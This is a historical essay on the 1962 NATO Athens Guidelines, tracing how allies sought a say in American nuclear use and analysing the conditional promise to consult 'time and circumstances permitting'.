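# The 1962 Athens Guidelines and NATO's Conditional Promise to Consult Before Nuclear Use

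## Who controlled NATO's nuclear weapons before 1962

The Athens Guidelines are understandings about nuclear consultation that ministers of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) approved in Athens in May 1962. In them, the United States and Britain promised to consult their allies before using nuclear weapons, "time and circumstances permitting". By then the United States kept thousands of nuclear warheads in Western Europe, and NATO planned to use them from the first hours of a major war. Much of the fighting would have taken place on the territory of members that had no nuclear weapons of their own and no agreed say in their use.

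### The alliance and its commanders

The United States, Canada and ten European states founded NATO in 1949 to defend one another against the Soviet Union, and by 1962 it had fifteen members. Under Article 4 of its treaty, members consult whenever one of them believes that its territory, independence or security is threatened. Under Article 5, each answers an armed attack on any of them with "such action as it deems necessary". *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of how NATO planned to take nuclear decisions, points out that this wording presumably left each member free to choose its weapons and to use them without asking anyone. Under the same wording, an ally that disliked an American decision could lawfully withhold the troops it had pledged, and NATO's defence plans depended on those troops.

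The North Atlantic Council is NATO's highest political body, and every member government has a seat on it. Foreign and defence ministers attend a few times a year. From 1952, permanent representatives with the rank of ambassador met in Paris between the ministers' meetings. Lord Ismay, NATO's first Secretary General, explained in a 1953 *Press Statement* for Belgian newspapers that the Council had real powers of decision, but that each representative could act only on the authority of his own government. Any question put to the Council therefore had to go to every member government.

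The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) commands NATO's forces in Europe. The post has always gone to a senior American officer, who also commands all American forces in Europe. In early 1962 that officer was General Lauris Norstad. *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas* (Lemnitzer, 1962), which the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff sent to the White House, described both roles. As SACEUR, Norstad had a multinational staff and four regional commands under him, two led by British officers and one by a French general. He commanded the American forces from a separate headquarters outside Paris. In either role, he needed the President's authorisation before he could use an American nuclear weapon.

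After France left the integrated military command in 1966, the Defence Planning Committee took over nuclear consultation from the Council. The Nuclear Planning Group, created in December of that year, discussed nuclear policy only in peacetime.

### A strategy of early nuclear use

NATO relied on nuclear weapons largely because its members would not pay for enough conventional forces to do without them. By the start of 1954, TIME reported, its planners had concluded that the land forces they expected to have could slow a surprise Soviet attack and were about as large as the allies felt they could afford. President Eisenhower's "New Look" also put atomic striking power ahead of balanced conventional forces, according to the official history by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1986). His Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, announced the policy on 12 January 1954. He argued that local defence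 needed the backing of "massive retaliatory power" and that the United States would rely mainly on its capacity to "retaliate instantly, by means and at places of our choosing". The doctrine became known as massive retaliation. Ten weeks after the announcement, Americans were still arguing about what Dulles had meant, according to TIME's *THE NATION* (1954).

NATO's military planners finished their own version that November, in a strategy paper called MC 48, and the Council approved it in December. MC 48, as published by NATO, argued that no defensive system then available could stop a determined air attack. The only practical way to keep Soviet atomic bombs off European targets was to destroy the means of delivering them at their bases, and that required an early atomic counter-attack. NATO would not start a war, but once one had begun, any time spent on consultation would leave Soviet bombers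 free to fly for longer.

NATO's planners tried to settle in peacetime who could authorize the use of nuclear weapons. During the drafting of MC 48, senior officers approved a passage under which a government that committed its forces to action under Article 5 would also be giving full authority to use atomic and thermonuclear weapons. An earlier draft tied that authority to the declaration of a general alert. *No Annihilation Without Representation* records that both passages were dropped and that the final paper did not mention the authority to use nuclear weapons, so NATO had agreed on how it would fight without deciding who would give the order.

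According to a memorandum of a meeting on 8 December 1954 (White House, 1954), Eisenhower insisted that if American troops were to stay in Europe, the United States must remain free to use atomic weapons on its own decision when those troops were in danger. The Council was about to consider MC 48, which might include a clause reserving final decisions to governments. Eisenhower agreed that if the clause was included, American officials should tell the British and French privately that Washington kept this power.

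### Pearson, Dulles and the meaning of consultation

The sharpest reply to massive retaliation came from Canada's foreign minister, Lester Pearson, who asked whose choosing Dulles meant. "Our" could mean the United States alone or the United States and its allies, and "instantly" seemed to leave no time to consult them. According to University of Toronto Libraries' *Context*, an introduction to a collection of Canadian documents from those months, even Pearson had to work out American intentions from public speeches and articles. In a speech in Washington on 15 March 1954, summarised in University of Toronto Libraries' *15 March 1954*, he used the slogan "No annihilation without consultation", a play on the American colonists' complaint about taxation without representation.

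Pearson wanted "an agreed collective decision", which goes well beyond consultation, but he also wanted it not to delay action in an emergency. He did not show how NATO's fourteen member governments at the time could achieve both. When reporters asked Dulles about the speech, he replied that Pearson had not meant to criticise American policy and that all the NATO allies knew the latest American views. The Canadian ambassador reported this reply home in a message summarised in University of Toronto Libraries' *20 March 1954*.

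Dulles gave the allies a fuller answer on 23 April 1954, in a closed session of the Council. He told the ministers that the United States would consult them about nuclear use, but that the method of consultation must not itself become a danger. *No Annihilation Without Representation* quotes his warning that in some emergencies "time would not permit consultation", because delay would endanger the safety that the allies had joined together to defend. He said the allies should therefore agree in advance, as far as feasible, on what to do in various circumstances. Eight years later, the Athens Guidelines included the same exception and also tried to settle as much as possible before a crisis.

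Dulles weakened the promise in the same session by saying that atomic weapons "must now be treated as in fact having become conventional", words he quoted again in a telegram that August, published by the US State Department (1954). If atomic weapons were conventional, their use required no separate political decision. It would follow once governments had put NATO's defence plans into effect, leaving little to consult about.

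At the open part of the meeting, Canada pressed its case with a resolution asking members to discuss new policies and plans in NATO before deciding on them, and the Council accepted it. In a telegram home, the US representative, Hughes (1954), gave the American answer that consultation was a means to an end and must not become so cumbersome that it prevented timely action. NATO's staff doubted that the resolution had changed much.

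Part of the trouble was that "consultation" could mean several things, which give an ally very different amounts of influence. Informing means telling an ally of a decision already taken. Dulles was claiming to have informed the allies when he replied to Pearson that they knew the latest American views. Consulting means hearing an ally's view before deciding, with no duty to follow it. Before the Geneva conferences of 1955, for instance, the American, British and French foreign ministers went through their plans with the other NATO members and then negotiated as they saw fit.

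A joint decision needs the agreement of both governments, so in practice each has a veto, the power to stop an action by refusing consent. Britain had such an arrangement for American nuclear forces on its soil, and Hansard (1962), the record of the British parliament, shows how easily joint decision was confused with consultation. On 16 May 1962, days after the Athens meeting, the Labour member Tom Driberg asked whether consultation "as far as it is possible" was the same as a joint decision. The Minister of Defence, Harold Watkinson, replied that he had been speaking of nuclear weapons in general, and that the agreement with the United States was certainly a matter for joint decision. The United States also had a veto over every ally that owned a missile but relied on an American warhead, because it could withhold the warhead.

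In the 1950s, the allies mostly received information rather than being consulted. A study of political consultation by NATO (1963) concluded that between 1952 and 1956 members often made statements to the Council, sometimes after the event, without any real exchange of views. During the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt, the other members at times received no information at all. The study blamed not only the great powers but also some of the smaller members, which asked to hear everything and then declined to give an opinion. Ismay's successor, Paul-Henri Spaak, called this habit "le refus d'opinion".

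### The stockpile in Europe

These distinctions mattered more as the weapons moved into allied territory. In late 1954 Washington decided to make nuclear weapons available to NATO forces to make up for the divisions the allies had failed to raise. The National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I* reports that officials in Bonn and Rome neither objected to storage on their soil nor asked when or how the United States might use the weapons.

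The larger step came in December 1957, when the Council accepted American intermediate-range missiles, to be at SACEUR's disposal, and agreed to stocks of American warheads in Europe. American forces would guard the warheads in peacetime and could hand them over to allied units in war. The US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) dates the stockpile decision to 19 December and explains it as the means of carrying out NATO's existing strategy, under which SACEUR was to count on tactical nuclear weapons from the outset. Under the resulting dual-key arrangement, the ally owned the aircraft or missile, the United States owned the warhead, and neither could fire without the other. American law required this split because it barred foreign governments from possessing American atomic weapons.

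In 1958 American officials assured Congress that the warheads would stay separate from the aircraft and missiles meant to carry them. But in January 1960 SACEUR put NATO's strike forces on quick reaction alert, with complete nuclear weapons aboard some allied planes and missiles. Members of Congress who toured the bases that year reported "serious doubt" that the few Americans guarding an armed foreign aircraft still possessed the bomb in the sense the law intended. They recommended fitting every warhead in NATO Europe with a permissive action link, a device that locks the weapon itself.

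President Kennedy, who took office in January 1961, held back further warhead shipments for allied forces while his staff studied the problem. The National Security Archive's *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records a meeting on 1 May 1962, three days before the ministers gathered in Athens. By then Kennedy had approved sending about 1,000 more warheads before the locks were ready. This would raise the number in Europe for allied forces from about 500 to roughly 1,580 by July. Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, conceded that the sequence was backwards. The United States had sold its allies the delivery systems first and so committed itself to supplying the warheads.

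Those figures exclude the weapons for America's own forces, and the full total for May 1962 is uncertain. The US government was still refusing to release yearly totals in 2015, according to the National Security Archive's *7,000 Warheads in NATO's Forces* (2015). Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, supplied two public clues. In September 1966, newspapers reported from his visit to Rome that NATO's forces had 7,000 warheads, twice as many as five years before, which implies about 3,500 in 1961. In a 1963 report to NATO, reproduced by History in Pieces, he said the number of tactical weapons had grown by almost 60% since early 1961. Applying that growth to the 3,500 gives about 5,600 by 1963. The total for May 1962 could therefore have been around 5,000, though the pause in shipments suggests it was lower.

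### Two fears after Sputnik

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to North America. Massive retaliation had assumed that the United States could devastate the Soviet Union and suffer much less itself. As Soviet missiles multiplied, European governments began to doubt that an American president would still use nuclear weapons to defend them. Dulles came to share some of that doubt. In a record released by the National Security Archive, he said reluctantly that the doctrine would remain valid but he no longer expected it to apply as it had.

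The European allies still feared that a US president might use nuclear weapons too soon, or over a conflict in Asia that then spread to Europe, and that they would suffer the Soviet retaliation. With the new stockpiles, they also worried that one of their own units might fire on the orders of SACEUR, an international commander, before its government had agreed.

Probably no single arrangement could have calmed both fears. An allied veto would have protected Europeans against a rash American decision, but it would also have given Moscow reason to think the weapons might never be used, and NATO's own theory held that the credible threat of using them kept the peace. People at the time spoke of fifteen fingers on the trigger, but a veto would have let any one of the fifteen members prevent firing. An American defence paper of 1958 called it "imperative" to avoid any appearance that the Council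 or a single ally could block nuclear use. Not every ally wanted the responsibility. In the mid-1950s some in the Danish government worried that if the public learned that Denmark had influence over a nuclear decision, it would press them to oppose firing.

Meanwhile, NATO was coming to expect smaller wars. Its 1957 strategy already allowed for "infiltrations, incursions or hostile local actions", and by the early 1960s many officials thought a Soviet seizure of West Berlin more likely than an invasion of the whole continent. In such a crisis, NATO might use a few nuclear weapons selectively, and the allies could have days to debate it. The argument for dispensing with consultation had always depended on the prospect of a massive surprise attack. As that became one possibility among several, the allies pressed harder for a say in nuclear use.

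NATO had no agreed guidance on who could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and its members disagreed about what the existing rules were. In 1960, General Adolf Heusinger, West Germany's most senior soldier, believed that SACEUR could not authorise the use of a nuclear warhead without the Council's unanimous approval. Others thought that American commanders already had advance authority to fire if attacked.

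## How the guidelines were agreed and what they promised

The negotiation that led to Athens lasted a year and began with an American request for ideas. In a speech in Ottawa in May 1961, Kennedy said that nuclear weapons must remain available for the defence of the whole NATO area, under "close and flexible political control" that met the needs of every member. He also offered NATO five submarines armed with Polaris nuclear missiles, and more later, subject to any "guidelines" on their control and use that the allies might agree. On 26 May the American representative on the Council extended the idea to some or all of NATO's nuclear weapons. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, he asked the allies how they could take an effective part in controlling the weapons. He said the Council could write general guidelines on use, and could also work out a "political method to facilitate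 consultation and decision on use". By May 1962 the allies had agreed the guidelines but had not agreed a method.

The Wilson Center's *Procedure for the decision to use nuclear weapons* (1961), a memorandum by foreign ministry officials dated 1 May, argued that any use of nuclear weapons other than in reply to an attack should require approval by a majority of NATO members, including the United States. Over the following months, the West German and Greek delegations each gave the Council a paper on nuclear control.

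### The dispute over "political authorities"

The Berlin crisis made the matter urgent. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August 1961, and by October the Council was considering a paper with instructions to NATO's commanders in case the crisis turned into fighting. France, Britain and the United States had written part of the paper. When other members questioned one of its sentences on 3 and 4 October, a note from NATO (1961) reminded them that all three would have to agree to any change.

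The draft required "a specific political decision" before commanders used nuclear weapons, but it was unclear who would make it. One passage left the choice among military plans to "the political authorities". Others referred to governments, or to governments acting through their representatives on the Council.

Dirk Stikker, a Dutch diplomat who had become NATO's Secretary General that year, tried to move the discussion along on 9 October. In *The Question of the Political Authorities*, Stikker (1961) started from Kennedy's Ottawa speech, which he read as a guarantee that the weapons would be available. He wrote that NATO had policies and plans for a war, but "NATO rules for employment do not yet exist!" He wanted civilians to control the weapons, but worried that political control might paralyse decision-making and so lead to surrender or "nuclear suicide".

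Stikker proposed sorting possible wars by how they might start. In an all-out nuclear attack, NATO would have to reply at once with every weapon it had, leaving no time to consult, so any political decision had to be taken beforehand. The Council could either authorise nuclear use in advance or advise the governments that owned the weapons to use them in such a case. Stikker thought the same solution might serve for an all-out conventional attack, if such an attack could be defined.

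Incursions and local fighting that got out of hand were much harder cases. Stikker thought them at least as likely as an all-out attack, because Moscow might try a limited action to see how far it could go. In these doubtful cases there would be "not much time but a sufficient margin" for governments to decide in something like the traditional way, once commanders had reported on the state of the fighting. He also wanted to limit any nuclear strikes to targets directly relevant to the incident.

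The Council still had to send the instructions, and on 17 October Stikker offered an interpretation that would let it do so without settling the larger question. He told the members that, until they decided otherwise, the political authority was the Council, acting unanimously. A member under attack could still defend itself as it saw fit, since Article 5 preserved that right, but collective action by NATO needed a Council decision. He said the unanimity rule might have to change one day, but members had to accept it for the moment.

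On paper, this gave every ally a veto over collective nuclear use, much as General Heusinger had believed in 1960. At Athens seven months later, the allies were promised only consultation. But the veto had little practical force, because only the President could release American warheads.

### What each side wanted

Dean Rusk, Kennedy's Secretary of State, made the first concrete American offer at the NATO ministers' meeting in Paris from 13 to 15 December 1961 (NATO 1961). He proposed two guidelines for how the President would exercise his authority over nuclear weapons, on the assumption that the President would keep that authority. At the same meeting, Rusk and McNamara invited the allies to consider what amounted to a new strategy. This made the allies harder to reassure, because American talk of limited war in Europe added to their existing doubts.

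Washington did not intend to offer much more for the time being. In instructions of January 1962, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission*, Rusk warned Thomas Finletter, the American representative on the Council, to expect "considerable pressure" over NATO's nuclear role. Finletter was to encourage discussion at once but use its early stages mainly to find out what the other members thought. If they asked about American commitments, he was to repeat the existing ones, notably Kennedy's at Ottawa, and go no further. He could tell them that American forces covered the targets of most concern to Europe and would continue to do so, which gave NATO time to think.

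Stikker was less patient, and on 23 January he circulated a paper on the political control of nuclear weapons. The Council discussed it twice without reaching a conclusion. He then spent 5 to 7 February in Washington, finding out what the Americans could accept.

The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* with Rusk records that he asked for a guarantee that the United States would maintain its nuclear weapons for NATO, a guarantee that it would deal with the targets bearing directly on Europe's defence, and guidelines on nuclear use. Agreement on these would give the ministers something definite to approve at Athens and leave more time for the difficult questions. His January paper had also listed weighted voting and a smaller deciding group, but he did not expect the allies to agree on either. He thought NATO had to reach some decision, because raising such sensitive questions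 and then deciding nothing could seriously damage it.

He also appealed to American interests. Washington wanted its allies to raise more conventional forces, and Stikker told Rusk that they would refuse as long as they doubted that the United States would use its nuclear weapons, or would maintain and improve the ones in Europe. If Washington reassured them on both points, he expected the atmosphere for a conventional build-up to be much better. He called this something of a paradox, since a government that feels safe under nuclear protection might see less need for extra divisions. But some allies took the American demand for more troops as evidence that Washington was backing away from nuclear weapons, and Stikker reasoned that a firm nuclear promise would counter that suspicion.

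Kennedy was not wholly persuaded. He told Stikker on 6 February that for many allies this complaint was just an excuse. Stikker conceded that he knew of one country that was deliberately holding back because it thought larger conventional forces would make the Americans more reluctant to use nuclear ones. British behaviour after Athens suggests that reassurance produced no quick results. On 9 May, as Hansard records, Watkinson told reporters that NATO's new strategy would take a considerable time to carry out. He saw no reason yet for Britain to contribute more than the 55,000 soldiers in Germany that a treaty already required. Britain was about 4,000 short of that figure, and he would not name a date for reaching it.

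Rusk questioned whether Europeans had faced what nuclear war meant. He told Stikker he felt that no NATO government would ask the United States to start one if the Soviets closed all access to Berlin the next day. Stikker agreed, but said Europeans were worried about a later stage, when fighting had begun and was going badly, and about how far Washington would let things deteriorate before it used nuclear weapons. Guidelines could address that worry by describing in advance when nuclear use would come into question.

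West Germany concerned Stikker most. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* on his meeting with Kennedy, German defence minister Franz Josef Strauss had flown from Bonn to see Stikker before the trip. Strauss complained that Germany had some 200 nuclear sites and that he did not really know what was in them, and he asked what became of German sovereignty in such a situation. Kennedy was sure that the Germans already knew a good deal and were really interested in the conditions for using the weapons. Stikker thought that more information would help, but that giving Germany a share in the decision mattered more.

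Stikker suggested that the other countries might delegate the final decision to the President, under guidelines agreed beforehand. The guidelines would cover a massive attack, nuclear and conventional, and then more doubtful cases. His proposal assumed that the allies had this authority to delegate, but nobody on the American side pointed this out. Kennedy told Stikker that control of nuclear weapons "must be absolute". Foy Kohler, an Assistant Secretary of State, added that under American law only the President could release them, so the United States had to keep a veto. An American offer to give up the veto might even make the allies doubt Washington's willingness to use the weapons.

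This explains why Washington kept asking the allies for proposals instead of proposing its own plan. Rusk feared that an American plan would divide NATO. Kohler thought that if the allies did not feel fully reassured, they should suggest something else. Kennedy agreed, and he also wanted to avoid amending the atomic energy law, which he expected to cause a bitter fight. Rusk was willing to accept his two December guidelines and to consider further ones sympathetically. He was also willing to consider any alternative to American control on which the allies could agree, a fairly safe offer because they were so far apart.

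Kennedy also discussed consultation in general in the same conversation. The allies were complaining that American diplomats had given the Russians papers on Berlin without clearing them with the Council, or even mentioning them. Kennedy thought NATO should have had the papers earlier, but he also thought that agreement was hard enough among three or four governments and that fifteen sets of views could paralyse a negotiation. He concluded that the United States should do its best to bring NATO along and give nobody an excuse to complain of inadequate consultation.

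Britain and France, the other two nuclear powers, responded differently. When Stikker raised wartime consultation with Harold Macmillan, the British Prime Minister, Macmillan told him to take it up with the United States. But Britain pushed for a committee that would share nuclear information with all members. Stikker twice let the French ambassador know that he would gladly discuss wartime consultation with President de Gaulle, but de Gaulle showed no interest.

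### From the April report to Athens

By 11 April, American officials were telling reporters that the Council had nearly finished a set of "guide lines". The Press' *Nuclear Arms* (1962), an agency report in a New Zealand newspaper, said the Europeans wanted some control over the American nuclear weapons committed to NATO and a guarantee that the United States would not reduce those weapons on its own. The officials added that the guidelines would not replace the pending proposal for a NATO missile force.

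On 17 April, Stikker submitted his special report on NATO defence policy, which ended with the guidelines. *Consultation is Presidential Business* (Burr 2005), a collection of declassified documents on nuclear consultation, describes the report as the product of Stikker's discussions with London and Washington.

The foreign and defence ministers took up the report in Athens on Saturday 5 May. McNamara gave a long and controversial account of American strategy and the dangers of nuclear war. The strategy now put more emphasis on conventional weapons, and if NATO could fight for longer with those, governments would have longer to consult before anyone used a nuclear one. Rusk offered sea-based missiles for a multilateral force, partly to give the Europeans a voice in decisions on nuclear use. The ministers approved the guidelines, which NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017), a collection from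 the alliance's archives, describes as the alliance's first initiatives to create consensus on nuclear policy.

At least one ally, Italy, was still weighing the results after the meeting. On 19 May, Aldo Ross, the chief of its defence staff, sent his minister, Giulio Andreotti, a paper on the advantages and disadvantages of accepting the Athens terms for nuclear war. According to the summary of that paper, *Memorandum by Chief of Defense Staff Aldo Ross to Minister of Defense* (Ross, 1962), the meeting had debated whether to answer a Soviet nuclear attack with nuclear weapons of equal strength.

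### Weapons, targets and information

Three of the Athens promises concerned matters other than the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the first, the United States confirmed that it would keep supplying the nuclear weapons NATO's defence required and would work with its allies on the basic plans and arrangements for them. Stikker had requested this guarantee in February, and it addressed the fear that Washington might withdraw weapons without asking. However, it gave no figure and left open who would judge what NATO's defence required.

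Second, Britain and the United States gave "firm assurances" that their strategic forces would deal with threats too great for the forces committed to NATO. These strategic forces were mainly long-range bombers and missiles outside SACEUR's command, and their targets included Soviet forces that could strike Western Europe. The assurance was a small concession for Washington, since Rusk had authorised Finletter to say much the same in January. It had some value for the Europeans, because NATO had no say over many of the weapons on which their survival depended.

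Third, the ministers set up a committee of all the members to exchange information about NATO's nuclear defences. Watkinson told Parliament that the committee was largely a British initiative. Allies could not give a useful opinion on nuclear use if, like Strauss, they did not know what was stored in their own countries. The committee gave them information but no control over the weapons. Watkinson did not expect the committee or the new assurances to immediately change where the weapons were, who held them or how NATO planned to use them.

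The committee also took on questions the ministers had not reached. In Hansard (1962), an MP asked Watkinson whether he and McNamara had agreed in Athens on the difference between tactical and strategic nuclear weapons. Watkinson replied that the conference had not discussed it and that Britain had wanted the committee to deal with such problems. In December, NATO (1962) reported that ministers had reviewed six months of work on exchanging technical information and had decided to intensify it.

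### The three cases

The promise to consult before using nuclear weapons varied with the kind of attack. *No Annihilation Without Representation* quotes the terms of the promise from a memorandum that the American Secretary of Defense sent to the President in May 1969.

If the Soviet Union attacked NATO with nuclear weapons, the possibilities for consultation would be "extremely limited". If it launched a large-scale conventional attack, the allies "anticipated" that consultation would take place. If a lesser or more ambiguous attack threatened the forces and territory it targeted, and existing conventional forces could not hold it back, the decision to use nuclear weapons "would be subject to prior consultation" in the Council.

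The promise became firmer as the attack became smaller. In the first case, the allies accepted that they would probably hear nothing in time. In the second, consultation was only "anticipated", so a government that did not consult could say that events had turned out differently. Only in the third was consultation a condition of the decision. Even then, no member had a veto, and the clause did not specify who would decide.

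In the third case, the question of nuclear use would arise only if the attack was serious and conventional defence was failing. Since West Germany and the other front-line states would provide much of that defence, this also gave them a reason to raise the forces that Washington wanted. With more troops, NATO could hold off more kinds of attack without having to make a nuclear decision.

The guidelines followed Stikker's October 1961 categories quite closely, with one important change. He had grouped an all-out conventional attack with a nuclear one, as a case that NATO might settle beforehand. At Athens the allies moved it to the cases on which they could expect to be consulted, which was a real gain for them. In the doubtful cases they received less than Stikker had envisaged. He had argued for a considered political decision by the alliance, if necessary without unanimity, but the guidelines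 offered only consultation before a decision.

Burr summarises the cases somewhat differently, saying that consultation would not be possible after an "unmistakable" Soviet nuclear attack but would be possible after a conventional attack or a smaller nuclear one. The two accounts agree about a massive nuclear strike but differ if the Soviet Union fired, for example, a single nuclear weapon at a ship. That seems to count as a nuclear attack under the 1969 wording, with little chance of consultation, while under Burr's summary the allies could still expect to be consulted.

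### The worldwide pledge and the place of the qualifier

Britain and the United States also said they intended to consult the Council about using nuclear weapons "anywhere in the world", if time permitted. Britain had sought a say over American nuclear use outside Europe since the Korean War. Other allies shared its fear of a war spreading from Asia, but Washington gave them no such assurance until 1962.

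The pledge was much wider than anything Stikker had proposed the previous autumn. He had advised the allies to begin with the weapons committed to NATO and to leave aside the American and British strategic bombers and the future French force. The pledge covered the use of any American or British nuclear weapon anywhere in the world, including a strike in Asia by an aircraft that had never come under a NATO commander.

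The wording of the qualifier varies between sources. An American record of 10 May 1962, from a briefing on Athens for the staff of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, gives it as "if time permitted". Burr's introduction to the declassified documents has "if time permits". Watkinson told Parliament on 16 May that the President was pledged to consultation "as far as it is possible in the time available". None of the three mentions circumstances, the second condition in the familiar phrase "time and circumstances permitting". The omission matters because almost anything can count as a circumstance, which makes that condition harder to check than a lack of time.

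The accounts also differ on how much of the promise the time qualifier covered. Both Burr and the American record attach it to the pledge on worldwide use. The three cases set different terms, and the clause on lesser attacks, as the 1969 memorandum quotes it, has no exception for lack of time. On this reading, the allies had one promise of prior consultation that did not depend on time, for the type of war in which they most wanted to be heard. Watkinson applied the qualifier more broadly, to the President's power over all American nuclear weapons. American officials took the same view in 1969, when they offered to reassure the allies that consultation would happen "if time permits" while avoiding any formal procedure. The narrow reading fits the quoted clauses better, but the broad one is the safer guide to how Washington and London understood their obligation.

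### What governments told the public

On 6 May NATO (1962) issued a communiqué that reported the three promises on weapons, targets and information almost in full. It left out the three cases, the pledge on worldwide use and any promise to consult before using nuclear weapons. It mentioned consultation on "nuclear defence policy", but this meant discussion in peacetime. In the sentence closest to the secret text, NATO stated that the Council had reviewed the action members would need to take in the "various circumstances" in which NATO might have to resort to nuclear weapons.

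The communiqué therefore made public that the United States would keep its weapons in Europe, but not whether the allies would have any say in firing them. Publishing only the assurances suited deterrence, because Moscow learned from them that the weapons were staying. Publishing the three cases would have revealed which attacks NATO meant to discuss before replying, and a Soviet planner might have concluded that a small attack would gain some time before NATO responded.

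Two Labour members of the British parliament pressed Watkinson for details. George Wigg asked him to publish a summary of the American proposals at Athens, and Watkinson replied that it would not be proper to go beyond the communiqué on other countries' proposals. Roy Mason asked him to explain how NATO would move from conventional to nuclear weapons. Watkinson refused to disclose the rules for using either, saying that this would not help to maintain "the strength of the deterrent". Earlier in the same sitting, however, he had revealed that the President was pledged to consult as far as time allowed. The public therefore heard of the promise in its most qualified form, while the firmer commitment to consult in the event of lesser attacks stayed secret.

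Another Labour member, Fred Mulley, agreed that the minister would be quite wrong to reveal the rules. He asked only for an assurance that they existed. Watkinson answered that NATO had set up the nuclear committee to look at "all these rules and procedures".

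## What the words "time and circumstances permitting" left to Washington

None of the rules the nuclear committee later examined took the decision to use nuclear weapons away from the President. The words "time and circumstances permitting" explain only part of the freedom that the United States kept at Athens. The rest came from the treaty, American practice and the meaning of consultation, and the United States would have kept it even if the allies had persuaded Washington to remove those words.

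### The treaty and the choice of weapon

The North Atlantic Treaty gave allies no legal right to be heard before the United States used nuclear weapons. Under Article 4, a government facing invasion could certainly have called for a Council meeting about the threat, but the article does not mention weapons, require members to talk before they act, or give the meeting any power over what a member does next. Article 5 lets each member choose its own response and act "forthwith" and "individually" as well as with the others. A President could therefore have sent his representative to a Council meeting on a Soviet offensive, kept silent about nuclear weapons, and ordered their use that evening.

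Some lawyers read Article 4 more generously. Kirgis (1979), in *NATO Consultations as a Component of National Decisionmaking*, treated it as a source of obligation. In 1954 Dulles acknowledged that the United States would consult its allies before retaliating massively, and Kirgis thought he was apparently recognising a duty that Article 4 already imposed. Kirgis described the worldwide pledge of 1962 as similar. On this reading, Athens made Washington's existing duty more definite, but the duty still did not extend to approval of a particular weapon.

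Kirgis also thought a firmer duty to consult might emerge from practice. In 1966 Washington bypassed its allies while negotiating the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, then consulted them after they objected forcefully. Kirgis argued that the United States was in effect accepting their claim to a right to be consulted, and that customary international law, the unwritten law that develops from what states do and accept as binding, comes about in this way. No such practice could form around nuclear use, because nobody attacked Western Europe and no President ordered a nuclear strike in its defence.

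American officials denied any legal duty to consult. Kirgis cites two statements from 1974, when NATO governments promised closer consultation in a declaration. The White House press secretary, Ronald Ziegler, said that consultation was not a "legally binding obligation". Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, said that "you can't wave a paper at somebody" and oblige him to consult against his will.

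### An authority that rested on practice

Only the President could release American nuclear weapons to a commander. Kohler told Stikker in February 1962 that this followed from existing legislation, and the White House had told the press the same thing in 1950. Both were wrong, according to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a history of how the rule arose, because no statute specified who could authorise nuclear use. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the weapons in the custody of a civilian commission and let the President direct it to hand them to the armed forces. The armed forces could not use weapons they did not hold, so his control of custody gave him control of use. The explicit rule came in September 1948 in NSC-30, a National Security Council paper that left the decision to the President "when he considers such decision to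 be required".

Rusk described the position to Stikker more accurately than Kohler did. In the U.S. State Department's record of their meeting, he called it a "de facto arrangement in which the decision essentially rests with the US". The difference affects what Washington could have promised. The law prevented a President from giving warheads to an ally, but if no statute governed the decision to use them, he could legally promise to hear the allies first, or even to seek their consent. The United States had promised in 1943 to seek Britain's consent, though that promise lapsed within five years.

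Kamp (2025), in *Basics of a New Nuclear Strategy for NATO*, writes that nobody ever seriously questioned the President's sole authority. That fits what the allies accepted at Athens, but it is a little too strong for October 1961, when Stikker was telling the Council that collective nuclear use needed its unanimous decision.

### Who judged the condition

The qualifier required somebody to decide whether there was time to consult and whether circumstances allowed it. The guidelines did not say who, so the judgment fell to the President, who alone knew when he was about to release a weapon. An ally that disagreed had nowhere to appeal, although the Council could have complained afterwards if it had survived. As Kirgis observed, people within a country can seek an injunction against a decision that will affect them, or insist on a study of its impact, but international law has no comparable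 mechanism.

The time condition left the President less discretion than the circumstances condition because it could be checked afterward. Headquarters log their messages, so anyone with the logs could work out how long passed between a commander's request and the explosion. If two days had passed and no ambassador had heard anything, lack of time would be a poor excuse. The check is imperfect because the logs wouldn't show how much time the allies needed, and the guidelines set no minimum.

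Officials could not easily have calculated one either. In January 1969 the new Secretary of State, William Rogers, sent President Nixon a survey of allied opinion, *The State of European Thinking about the NATO Tactical Nuclear Weapons Issue* (Rogers, 1969). It described a NATO study of how to speed up the release of atomic demolition munitions, small nuclear charges meant to block an invader's route, particularly through mountains. A major uncertainty was how long the decision would take, which nobody could quantify.

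"Circumstances" is even harder to check than "time". The word covers real obstacles, such as bombs cutting the lines between Paris and the allied capitals, or a government fleeing. It could equally cover a fear that an ally would leak the news, or a suspicion that several would object. A President who gave such a reason might be sincere, and no one could use a log to show that he was wrong.

"Time and circumstances permitting" leaves Washington much freer than "if time permitted", the wording in the American record of May 1962. Later writers have treated the two phrases as equivalent. Kamp, for instance, quotes "if time permitted" but takes it to mean that both time and circumstances had to allow discussion. He also notes that NATO's most recent public document on nuclear policy, from 2012, contains no rules for consultation.

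### Listening without obeying

Without the qualifier, the United States would have had to consult its allies before every use of a nuclear weapon, even under missile attack, and a President who fired before consulting would have broken a clear promise. But he could still have fired after consulting, even if all fourteen allies objected. Hansard records Watkinson telling Parliament after Athens that the President had "the ultimate decision" over all American nuclear weapons. Watkinson mentioned the pledge to consult in the same sentence and saw no conflict between the two.

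American officials later resisted anything that might have turned allied views into a decision. *No Annihilation Without Representation* gives two examples. In February 1969 Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, told NATO's Secretary General that detailed procedures would threaten to "paralyze the decisionmaker". In May 1974 Donald Rumsfeld, speaking for the United States at a NATO meeting, said that consultation did not aim at "the development of a collective view". A President can set aside fourteen separate opinions more easily than one shared by fourteen governments, so Rumsfeld's position would have reduced even the political weight of the allies' views.

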